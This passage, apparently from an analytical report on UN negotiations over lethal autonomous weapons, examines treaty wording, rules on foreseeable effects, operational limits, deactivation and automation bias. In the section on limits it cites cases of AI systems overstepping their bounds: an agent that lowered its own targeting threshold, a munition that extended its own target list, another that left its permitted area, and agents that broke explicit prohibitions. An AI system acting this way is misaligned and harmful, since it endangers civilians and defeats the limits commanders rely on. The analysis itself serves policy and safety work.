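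Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland considered the sentence a loophole for another reason. Ireland said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates and the more area it covers. For example, if a pilot marks a truck outside a depot at noon and the munition follows it until four, the munition may strike the truck outside a school. Brazil wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the moment of engagement, and later proposed "circumstances" in place of "moment". Israel replied that what matters is who determines the target, and that a person has already made that judgement. China pointed out that weapons which wait for a target to set them off have existed since the First World War, so a condition about the moment would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. Singapore added that people can only anticipate the circumstances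 of an attack, not determine them, since weather and enemies change. It suggested that people should "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil rejected this because it would still exclude a weapon whose operators had picked a target without knowing the conditions in which the weapon would strike.

Brazil's concern applies much more strongly to some weapons than to others. An exception does little harm when guidance takes over for only the last ten seconds, because the pilot's judgement is still recent. But if a munition can follow its target for hours, the choice of target determines much less about the eventual strike, as the hypothetical strike at the filling station showed. A time limit would separate these cases better than the word "circumstances", but In den Bosch's statement did not mention one.

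Word order also matters. The ICRC, Bangladesh and several other delegations asked for "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each member, but In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets". Under that wording, if staff have identified a convoy as a group, a weapon that chooses among its vehicles can fall outside the characterization, even though a recognition error at that step can kill people. For example, the weapon could attack an ambulance that has joined the convoy.

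### Networks without a fixed weapon

Armies increasingly connect sensors, computers and launchers that belong to different units, so a weapon is not always a single object. Earlier drafts required the parts of an autonomous weapon system to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari interprets this phrase as covering only the parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so under this reading the station would not be part of the system. The adopted wording, "operating together", is looser. In den Bosch told delegates that it meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

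Sari's main objection is that in a network, the combination of components that counts as the weapon may change with the circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance. On Monday, for example, a quadcopter spots a vehicle, a server classifies it and a loitering munition strikes. On Tuesday, a ground radar supplies the first report and a different battery fires. The army has used two autonomous weapon systems, or perhaps one whose components changed, and it may not have planned either combination. A treaty that requires states to declare or test each system would have to specify whether these count as one system or two.

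Sari's other objection is that the paragraph, because it depends on capability, might cover a sensor or computer merely for being able to contribute to a strike. States might then have to carry out a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it. At least one delegation, South Africa, welcomed some of this breadth, supporting the new wording because it covered functions that a system performs as part of a broader set of systems.

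A broad definition of a system helps a treaty address unforeseen behaviour. The two munitions that raised each other's confidence about a tractor would each have passed a test alone, so a definition limited to individual munitions would have missed the cause. However, states cannot approve in advance a combination that forms during a battle. They could reduce this problem by approving the rules under which parts may connect, instead of listing every combination.

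### A category for learned software

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that definitions like the Pentagon's group very different machines together. Critics point out that such definitions could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The older Harpy tracks radars in a simple, predictable way, and the researchers think existing regulation already deals with it. A system that relies on machine learning can fail in stranger ways. If its makers train it on many landscapes but repeatedly adjust it based on trials in temperate Europe, it may get worse in tropical settings, even though its training data included them. The researchers are equally critical of definitions that are too narrow. One influential proposal covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which would leave out most weapons now in service.

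The paper instead proposes extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and the machine learning must create specific risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the system must take part in targeting or the use of force with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it. Software that only advises on lethal force can qualify.

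Unlike paragraph 25, this category leaves out weapons that follow hand-written rules but includes decision-support software, which the rolling text would not have covered, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It could also include the second version of the drone if the tracker depends on machine learning, whereas paragraph 25 excludes that version when a pilot picks the target. An army might argue that the learning isn't "necessary", since a pilot can still fly the drone by hand. The category would also cover a munition that switches between human-authorised and autonomous modes, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues think strict definitions risk missing.

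The Patriot shootdowns count against limiting a treaty to software that uses machine learning. The computer that mistook a Tornado for a missile used rules that programmers had written, so such a treaty would not have covered it. The first criterion also requires judging how the software was built and what risks it poses before anyone has seen it misbehave, so it is less purely a test of behaviour than the paper suggests. A state that wanted to avoid meeting the criterion could dispute either judgement while keeping its code secret.

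The ICRC opposes narrowing for a different reason. Every later provision in the set of elements depends on the characterization, so a weapon excluded from paragraph 25 is excluded from the rest as well. Wording that names no technology may also last longer than a definition built around neural networks, which could date quickly. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the characterization was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

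The December draft's breadth is a less serious problem because the draft prohibits only particular weapons and uses, such as weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Other autonomous weapons remain legal, subject to duties such as human control and testing. States could therefore keep the broad characterization and use the two criteria to decide which systems need stricter testing, which is close to the purpose Simmons-Edler and colleagues designed them for.

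## The rule that a weapon's effects must be foreseeable

A treaty that covers a weapon must also specify what states may not do with it. The most direct way to deal with unpredictable software is to ban the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The expert group included such a rule in paragraph 32 of its set of elements. The idea behind the rule predates autonomous weapons by several decades.

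### From the 1977 protocol to the expert group

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4)(a) and (b) cover attacks that are not directed at a specific military target and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Article 51(4)(c) covers attacks with weapons or methods "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol", even if they are aimed accurately. Poisoning a well is a standard example, because a soldier can choose which well to poison but cannot control who drinks from it.

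This provision is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A loitering munition's warhead has a known blast radius, so in one sense its effects are limited wherever it explodes. But what it will hit is uncertain, and lawyers could treat that uncertainty as a problem of aim or of effects.

Article 51(4)(c) also contains nothing about anticipating effects, but other duties in the protocol depend on foresight. A commander must call off an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and cannot form that expectation without some idea of what the weapon will do. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made this argument to the expert group in September 2026. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, they said that predictability is not a separate requirement of humanitarian law, but that the duties of precaution and proportionality presume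 it.

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This went further than the 1977 protocol because it applied to design as well as use, and because it would have required people to understand a weapon's effects as well as contain them.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS text moved back toward the protocol's wording. Part III, paragraph 2 prohibits the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of use. The draft dropped "designed", "understood" and "explained" from the ban, but "anticipated" does not appear in the 1977 wording either. Because the test depends on circumstances, an army might lawfully launch a munition over empty desert but not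 over a fishing port. A separate paragraph bans the use of weapons that are indiscriminate everywhere.

The ban's wording is ambiguous. It could forbid an attack if people can't anticipate its effects or can't control them, or only if they can do neither. Another paragraph of the same draft supports the stricter reading, since it directs states to ensure that effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". That paragraph also specifies whose foresight counts, which the ban leaves open. It would not be enough for the manufacturer to be able to predict the munition's effects if the crew launching it could not.

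### What changed in September 2026

The draft report of July 2026 still contained the ban, as paragraph 32, and the ICRC listed it among the provisions that states had to retain. The United States opposed it. On 2 September its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the language was unclear and duplicated another paragraph. The delegate said the United States could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting, but did not want a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions already covered. The United States also wanted paragraph 31, on weapons unlawful by nature, to use "must not be used". Russia asked for "must not" instead of "it is prohibited" in paragraph 33.

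Hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that used the word "must", so the rule seems to have stayed in the report with a milder verb. "It is prohibited" can sound as though the document is creating a ban, while "must not" can remind states of a duty they already have. Türkiye interpreted "must" in the second way. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the "must" provisions reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that it did not accept these provisions as settled customary law, which would bind even states that had not joined the protocol.

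The chair, In den Bosch, made a larger change on 3 September, when he removed a neighbouring paragraph. In the December draft, that paragraph had told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the ban on unforeseeable effects limits when an army may launch a weapon, but not how many it may build.

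Like the other elements, the rule is not legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the adopted text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty.

### Erratic behaviour, limited effects

The ban applies to a weapon's effects, which can be much easier to foresee than its behaviour. Suppose a warship launches small interceptor drones that turn so sharply and often that nobody can predict their paths. Each has fuel for ninety seconds, and no other ship or aircraft is within twenty kilometres. The captain still knows that all the drones will end up in the sea nearby. That is enough to judge the risk to civilians, so the rule should allow the launch.

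A weapon can also behave very regularly and still, in rare cases, cause a disaster. Suppose an army has two weapons and plans to carry out 1,000 attacks with one of them. Weapon A has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the wrong object in each attack, independent of the other attacks. Weapon B normally makes no errors, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its software has a flaw that makes every attack go wrong.

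| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one attack goes wrong | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of errors in 1,000 attacks | 10 | 1 |
| Usual result | 4 to 16 errors | No errors |
| Chance of more than 30 errors | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Weapon B is ten times safer on average, but its results vary much more. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about 3 errors for weapon A and about 32 for weapon B.

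Shared flaws are a realistic worry because munitions of the same type usually run the same software. If a marking causes an error in one, it will probably cause the same error in the others under similar conditions. Human gunners differ more from one another, but they can also share a source of error, as the Patriot crews did when they all mistook an F/A-18 for a missile.

The rule probably bans neither weapon if lawyers assess one attack at a time, as the phrase "effects in attack" encourages them to do. In a single attack, weapon B is less likely than weapon A to go wrong, and if one warhead can do only modest harm, the commander can anticipate and limit the effects of both weapons. Even if lawyers assess 1,000 attacks this way, no assessment includes the possibility that all of them go wrong.

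The answer changes if the army launches all 1,000 munitions together and treats them as a single attack. With weapon A, the commander can expect about ten wrong strikes and judge whether the harm would be excessive. That harm might still make the attack unlawful, but it would be foreseeable. With weapon B, there is a small chance that every warhead will hit the wrong thing, and nothing in the plan would limit the damage. On this reading, the rule bans the attack with weapon B, even though weapon A makes more errors on average.

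The army could make weapon B acceptable without changing its software by launching fifty munitions at a time and checking the results before launching more. A shared flaw would then cause fifty wrong strikes instead of 1,000, and the average would fall from 1 error to 0.05. The rule would forbid one way of using weapon B rather than the weapon itself. This is one reason states also discuss caps on area, time and the number of attacks. But the checks have to reveal the errors, and they may not when one burnt-out vehicle looks much like another from the air.

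The example also assumes the 1 in 1,000 figure. A real army would have no such figure for a flaw that nobody had found, and weapon B might pass every test if the flaw appeared only in unfamiliar conditions. The army could still limit the damage by launching fewer munitions at once. Requiring effects to be "limited" would then protect civilians better than requiring them to be "anticipated", because a cap on the damage does not depend on a good estimate of how likely the flaw is.

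### Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

The ban does not require the weapon's own functions to be predictable. States argued separately, in a sub-paragraph numbered 39(c) or 40(c) depending on the draft, over whether autonomous weapons must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The December draft included none of these four terms, but by the summer of 2026 the chair's text required all four qualities.

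Pakistan explained most clearly why the text needed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Under the set of elements, people are expected to decide whether an attack will be lawful based on its anticipated effects. They can do so only if they can foresee how the system will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators need explainability and traceability to find out what happened and who is accountable. The United Kingdom described traceability more technically, as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs.

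Most of the disagreement came out on 2 September. Mexico and Peru supported strong wording. Mexico considered the terms "predictability" and "reliability" crucial for human control and accountability, while Peru wanted to keep them and also mention traceability and explainability. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other member, also supported keeping both terms. Its delegate said that any responsible user or commander must want a weapon to have both qualities, and called the existing wording "ordinary common sense", according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

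Other states accepted the terms but not as absolute requirements. An earlier version had required the weapons to be "adequately" predictable, but In den Bosch had removed the qualifier because delegations found it ambiguous. France proposed restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently", with support from Australia, Singapore and Japan, and the United Kingdom also asked for "sufficiently". Australia said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects lawful. The United Kingdom wanted to drop "traceable" because it overlapped with "explainable".

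Russia's delegate objected that the terms "predictability", "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, both in meaning and in how states would apply them. Russia was willing to help define the terms but said that agreeing to them undefined would be problematic. The objection is fair, even though Russia opposes new restrictions, because two states could accept the word "predictable" and then hold their weapons to very different standards.

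Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute suggested avoiding the labels and writing what each one requires into other paragraphs. For traceability, they proposed that states keep records such as operational logs. They thought paragraph 32 already covered predictability, because a weapon is essentially predictable if people can anticipate its effects. The warship's interceptors are an exception, since their effects are foreseeable but their paths are not. Effects matter more than paths for protecting civilians, though, so the group would have lost little by leaving predictability to paragraph 32.

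The revised draft of 3 September kept the four disputed terms and clarified what they required. But after the group had adopted its report, In den Bosch summarised the measures for reducing risk without mentioning any of those terms. According to the UN transcript, he told the preparatory committee that the measures rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which presents a paper by Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland, records that the group repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it. The states that wanted strong wording therefore seem to have ended up with a duty to make weapons understandable, which is weaker because a crew can understand that a munition becomes erratic over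 a port without being able to predict what it will do there.

### Whether the rule only restates existing law

The rule's defenders partly support the American complaint that paragraph 32 duplicates existing law. Panama wanted to keep the paragraph because it reflects the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC takes a similar view, but adds that the paragraph puts that prohibition into practice when combined with the requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. If those requirements were removed, so was much of the practical detail.

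But restating a general rule for a particular weapon can still be useful. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines prohibits their indiscriminate use, which the general law of war already prohibited. It also adds duties specific to mines, such as recording the location of pre-planned minefields. And it binds states that never ratified Additional Protocol I, such as the United States.

A protocol on autonomous weapons could work in the same way. It could apply the ban on indiscriminate attacks to states outside Additional Protocol I and establish that a commander must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects as well as limit them. At present, lawyers can only infer the duty to anticipate from the rules on precaution and proportionality. The objection is therefore stronger against the present text than against a future treaty. Türkiye reads paragraph 32 as leaving every state's obligations unchanged.

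The United States also called the paragraph unclear. This is difficult to reconcile with its other complaint, because if a rule is unclear, it is hard to be sure that another rule already requires the same thing. A more charitable reading is that putting a vague rule beside an established one invites disputes about whether the two differ.

### How much unpredictability is too much

Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. An unguided artillery shell can land a hundred metres or more from its aim point at long range, and armies have used such shells lawfully for generations. A rule that banned all uncertainty would therefore ban artillery. The rule could instead ban only unacceptable uncertainty, but someone would then have to make the difficult decision of what counts as "unacceptable". In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Liivoja lists this open-endedness among the main problems with predictability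 as a standard, along with the difficulty of setting criteria in advance. Liivoja also says that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term "predictability".

Artillery also suggests part of an answer. Gunners do not know where the next shell will land, but tables show them how widely shells scatter at each range, so they can keep that whole area away from a school or decline to fire. The law permits this scatter because gunners know its size and can plan around it. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon's effects would count as anticipated if its users could estimate beforehand, from good evidence, how bad the outcome might be. The munition over the fishing port would not meet this standard, even if it happened to hit the right target, because nobody had tested it near harbour radars.

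This still leaves open how large a risk is acceptable. Under Australia's version of "adequately", the answer depends on whether people can judge that an attack is lawful. That is nearly circular, because whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how well they can foresee its effects. But the principle of proportionality gives the test some content. A lot of uncertainty could be acceptable in an attack on a radar in empty desert, but very little if the radar were beside a hospital.

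Civil aviation regulators use a more exact method, setting the acceptable probability of a failure according to how serious it would be. They accept fairly frequent minor faults, but a failure that would probably destroy an airliner must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A similar scale for autonomous weapons would be stricter about weapon B's 1,000 simultaneous errors than about the same number of errors spread over many campaigns. But aircraft makers have long records of how parts fail in known conditions, while armies have no comparable record for learned software facing an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Testers would have to measure such small error rates, and states would have to agree on how much risk one country's army may impose on another country's civilians, which engineers cannot calculate.

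Armies also have reason to be wary of the word "predictable" because they want to surprise their enemies. This conflict is smaller than it looks, because a munition can vary its route at random and still stay within an area and a set of targets that its own commander knows. It is harder for an army to prove to other states that its weapon is predictable, because the evidence may also help them avoid or deceive it.

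Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should define what predictability requires. For paragraph 32, that could mean requiring commanders to consider the worst credible outcome of a whole operation as well as the likely outcome of each attack. A commander with weapon B would then have to account for the possibility of 1,000 errors before launching the first munition.

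## Limits on targets, area, time and self-modification

A rule about foreseeable effects gives little protection against a fault that nobody has foreseen. States have therefore also discussed limits that confine a weapon whatever goes wrong inside it. Similarly, an electrician chooses a household fuse based on how much current the wires can carry, without knowing which appliance will fail.

Part III, paragraph 7 of the December draft by the GGE on LAWS contains most of these limits. Under this paragraph, states should restrict the types of targets a system attacks, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it makes on its own. They should also prevent it from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it destroys or disables itself. They should keep it inside a defined perimeter and restrict it to military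 objects. The paragraph gives no figures. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that a later version set no maximum area or time, so an army could comply with an operating area twenty kilometres wide or two hundred.

### What each limit contains

The limits differ in how well they work against the five causes of out-of-scope behaviour: unfamiliar conditions, a mistaken goal, changed software, interacting systems and general-purpose agents.

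| Limit | What it contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Some errors in unfamiliar conditions | A mistaken goal, an update that harms recognition, false reports from other systems |
| Area and duration | Part of the harm from any cause within the weapon | Errors inside the area and time, an agent elsewhere that picks the targets |
| Number of attacks | Repeated errors from any cause | The first error, and errors spread over many weapons |
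| No self-modification | Changes a system makes to its own mission, including an agent's edits to its settings | Updates that people install, and anything a system does within its parameters |
| Deactivation | Any cause, if a person notices in time and the command arrives | Fast errors and unnoticed ones |

Fewer civilian objects look like tanks than like military vehicles in general, which is a reason to limit a munition to attacking only tanks. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, makes this argument for limiting target types in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*. But the limit applies to whatever the software labels a tank, so it fails when the label is wrong. It also would not have prevented the strike at the filling station, because the radar truck was a permitted target.

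The ICRC wants a narrower rule that would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, and can lose that status very quickly. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same on both trips, so no camera can detect the change and better recognition software cannot fix the error. The December draft's phrase "military objects" came close to the ICRC's rule, but the July 2026 draft is weaker because it leaves the restriction out.

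A limit on area keeps a weapon over ground that its users have studied, and it stops a weapon with a mistaken goal from pursuing that goal in the next town. It does not help if the software misclassifies an ambulance inside the permitted area as an armoured carrier. A commander can reduce that risk by choosing an area where ambulances are unlikely, such as open sea, but most wars are fought on land where people live.

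A shorter mission leaves less time for conditions to change and gives the software fewer chances to make a mistake. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives an example from factory inspection. If software judges each image correctly 95 per cent of the time and an item requires 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 per cent. With five images it would be about 23 per cent. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A munition's errors are less so, because successive pictures of the same harbour resemble each other, but a shorter search still gives the software fewer objects to misjudge.

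The limits on munitions do not restrain an AI agent that works in a headquarters. The agent that lowered the confidence threshold to find eight more targets still sent each munition to a place its operators had approved, for one attack, within the permitted time. The rule against self-modification might apply if the threshold counted as a mission parameter and the agent as part of the weapon, but both are doubtful when an officer approves the target list.

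### A ceiling on wrongful attacks

A cap on the number of attacks is the only limit that lets people calculate the worst case, though it does not prevent the first error. If N systems may each make k attacks before a person authorises more, a fault they all share can cause at most N × k wrongful attacks. That maximum is 200 for fifty systems with four attacks each, and 10 for ten systems with one attack each. Calculating it does not require knowing what the fault is or how likely it is, so the cap is especially useful for learned software.

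The figure assumes that the cap holds, and it covers only one round of authorisation. If the person who authorises the next round has not noticed the fault, the count starts again, and ten systems with one attack each reach 200 wrongful attacks after twenty rounds. Suppose the review after each round has a probability d of revealing the fault, and every attack goes wrong until it does. The average total is then N × k ÷ d. For the ten systems, that is 20 wrongful attacks if reviews reveal the fault half the time, but 200 if they reveal it one time in twenty, which cancels out the whole advantage of the smaller force.

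The December draft refers to "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously", which could mean the number per weapon or the number across the whole operation. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it can attack only once even without a rule. An army that launches 2,000 of them would comply with a cap of one attack per weapon while risking 2,000 wrongful attacks, so a useful cap has to limit the total for the operation.

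Even the vaguer wording was in doubt by the group's last session. Human Rights Watch (2026) had said states should keep the earlier draft's restriction on the number of engagements. The chair, In den Bosch, then suggested a text without it. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC and Nigeria asked him to put it back, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of attacks, but it wanted more concrete text. It described a limit on the number of attacks before "some kind of reauthorization" as a very practical way to keep a system in line with its commander's intent. Norway had the better argument, because "scale" doesn't give a commander anything to count.

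### When a weapon changes its own mission

The rule on self-modification addresses the munition that added a coastguard radar to its target list. States mostly disagreed about how large a change the rule should cover and who may approve one. The December draft prohibits the system from modifying its parameters "significantly", and a version from the last session used "substantially". On 3 September In den Bosch replaced "substantially" with "material" because he found it unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. "Material" is hardly clearer, since adding one radar signature to a list of forty is a small edit but can add a whole class of civilian objects to the targets. A better test would be whether the change lets the weapon attack targets or areas that it could not attack before.

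Belgium asked which human has to approve a change. As the text stood, an employee of the manufacturer could approve a system's proposed change without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium wanted the approval to come from "a human operating the system". Israel objected to requiring approval at all, because a system might lawfully update within constraints that people had set beforehand, with nobody involved at the time. It proposed to prohibit only modifications that would violate humanitarian law. That would only restate existing law, and it would let the munition extend its own target list until an addition led to an unlawful strike.

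Türkiye accepted the final paragraph, but with its own interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript from shortly before adoption, it understands that a weapon may still act autonomously within limits that a person has "previously authorized", and it gave self-protection and navigation as examples. This is sensible for navigation, since a munition should not need permission to fly around a hill. But the interpretation makes the rule only as strict as the original authorisation. If a commander approves attacks on "air-defence radars, including any the system identifies in flight", the munition can keep adding signatures without modifying its parameters. Self-protection is a harder case because it might mean dodging a missile or attacking whoever fired it, and in attacking, the weapon would be choosing a target.

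The December draft specifically mentions real-time machine learning. Stadelmann and colleagues report that the vast majority of deployed machine-learning systems do not learn in use, because their makers fix the weights before release. So at present the rule matters more for simple changes to stored data, such as target lists, boundaries and confidence thresholds. It does not cover agents whose behaviour changes with what they have read, as in Vaid's experiments, or updates that a technician installs, which belong to the legal review of modified weapons.

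### What holds a weapon to its limits

A weapon's makers can enforce a limit with hardware, with a separate program, or through the learned software itself. Hardware limits are the hardest to defeat. For example, no software fault can keep a munition with four hours of fuel in the air for five. Timers that disarm or destroy a weapon are old technology, and the CCW already has a standard for them. Its amended mine protocol of 1996 requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that disables the mine, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Testers can check these figures, which allow for some failures, as any realistic limit on a mass-produced device must.

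A separate program can enforce finer limits than a fuel tank can. American F-16 fighters carry software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, whatever the reason. A similar guard in a munition would check the time, the position and the number of attacks made, and would keep the warhead from arming outside the limits. Engineers can write its few rules by hand and test nearly every combination of inputs. It should run on its own processor, where the learned software cannot change it. The agent in the headquarters could lower its threshold only because somebody had left the settings file editable.

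Makers could also train the learned software to respect the limits, but this is the weakest method. In training, a limit is only one of several things that affect the software's score, so the software may break the limit if doing so scores higher, as the munition did when it left its box to keep searching. A fault that affects what the software does may also affect how it applies the limit. Written instructions are not much safer, since some of Vaid's agents broke an explicit prohibition. Makers also can't rely on the software to stop in strange conditions, because it often doesn't signal that an input is unfamiliar. Methods for estimating uncertainty help, as Stadelmann and colleagues note, but they don't solve this problem.

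The limit on target types depends on the software that recognises targets. A clock is enough to enforce a four-hour limit, but only the recognition software can identify an object as a tank. A separate program could add crude checks, such as blocking attacks on anything shorter than six metres, but that would protect most cars and not a bus. An army that wants reliable limits should therefore rely more on area, time and the number of attacks than on the list of permitted targets.

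### Deactivation and lost links

An operator who sees a munition heading for the wrong object can stop it only if there is still time and a working radio link. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that kill switches give meaningful control only if the operator has time to intervene. According to the United Nations transcript, Finland reminded delegates that every weapon has a point of no return, but added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point. That is an advantage over an artillery shell, though it relies on the software that may have chosen the wrong target.

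Jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, and armies jam most heavily where the fighting is. A weapon's makers therefore have to decide in advance what it does when it loses contact. If it carries on, an enemy's jamming can prevent the operator from stopping the attack. If it shuts down, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and drone makers in Ukraine added autonomy largely to prevent that. China told the group that some small systems already deactivate automatically when they lose contact. That may suit a cheap drone, but few armies would accept it for every weapon.

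A timer that restarts at each contact is a possible compromise. The munition might keep searching for ten minutes after its last signal and then disarm itself. At 150 kilometres an hour it could fly 25 kilometres in that time, so it would also need an area limit. Jamming can weaken the area limit too, because the guard program usually gets its position from satellite signals. If those signals fail and the position could be off by two kilometres, the guard program would have to treat the last two kilometres inside the boundary as forbidden. The stop command also needs protection, or an enemy could send a false one.

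The December draft allows either a way to deactivate the system in a timely manner or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, so losing the link to a system need not violate it. The United States wanted to replace "in a timely manner" because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a system once it no longer serves its military purpose. This wording comes from the mine protocol's provisions on scattered mines other than anti-personnel ones, which call for feasible measures rather than the firm figures set for anti-personnel mines. The American test addresses weapons left over after their mission. It might not cover a munition diving on a hospital's generator, which may still be serving its purpose as far as its owners know. A second American proposal, for feasible measures to redirect,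 suspend or cancel an engagement, comes closer to covering that case. Article 36 warned in 2024 against treating deactivation as a solution in itself, and the possibility of jamming supports that warning.

### Human judgement and control

The December draft presents all these limits as ways to achieve "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement is a person's decision about whether an attack is lawful and sensible. Control is whatever makes the weapon carry out that decision, including boundaries and timers as well as manual steering. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control depends on the circumstances, so a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a munition over a city.

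The phrase was already a compromise. Belgium recalled that many states had first asked for "meaningful human control". The United States resisted even the softer version. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US objection in 2025 that states understood such terms differently and that combining them into a single standard invited more interpretations. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes how the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead in March 2026. Many delegations found that insufficient.

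In den Bosch then reversed the order to "control and human judgement" and moved the reference to context to a separate paragraph on factors to consider. The adopted elements kept the new order. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise a system continuously. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan warned that if only the judgement is explicitly human, a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself.

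States had a more practical disagreement about when people have to exercise control. Under the text In den Bosch proposed, people could do so directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan argued that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith before launch, even if it could do little to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care may require a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Ireland therefore wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

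Norway's answer to Singapore, which the others could have built on, was that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to make it then. Otherwise they need not be in contact with the weapon. A missile interceptor that flies for ten seconds leaves no time for circumstances to change, so a decision made beforehand is enough. A munition that searches for four hours might start over an empty road and end over a funeral. Its commander needs either a link to it or, in place of that supervision, limits tight enough that the first judgement stays valid.

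States also disagreed over whether the limits are requirements. The ICRC said that autonomous weapons need all of them, with details that vary from case to case. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Israel described them as practical tools. Norway approved of the chair's opening sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but such wording gives armies poor guidance. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory committee after the adoption that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves.

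### Whether operators catch errors in time

All this assumes that the person with the stop button will use it when necessary. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Even diligent operators can develop it. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who approves everything is right just as often, and soon learns that checking rarely finds an error. Time pressure makes the bias worse. If one operator supervises twenty munitions and each requests approval every two minutes, the operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each.

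Very little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 measures how often operators catch the errors of AI weapons. Most of it is argument and expert opinion. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that learned software makes errors unlike human ones, so operators who don't understand how it works will not know where to look. They also argue that neither a person's presence nor a formal veto is enough for meaningful control. Varella reports that in early 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the oversight needed to protect civilians from fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This was his judgement rather than a measured result, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models in such weapons.

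The best-documented cases remain the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which crews accepted the computer's wrong label. They don't show how often crews make this mistake, because accident inquiries don't record the times when a crew noticed an error and held fire.

The December draft tells states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", and to provide understandable interfaces and training. An army could comply without learning whether its operators catch errors. Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into an ordinary bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. Armies could similarly insert false targets into exercises and count how many the operators reject. This would give an estimate of d, the chance that a review reveals a fault, which a commander could use to decide how many weapons to launch before the next review. If operators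 caught only one planted error in five, a force limited to ten attacks between reviews should expect about fifty wrongful attacks from a shared fault before anyone stopped it. Real faults may well be harder to notice than planted ones, so the true number would probably be higher.

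## Testing and legal review of systems that change

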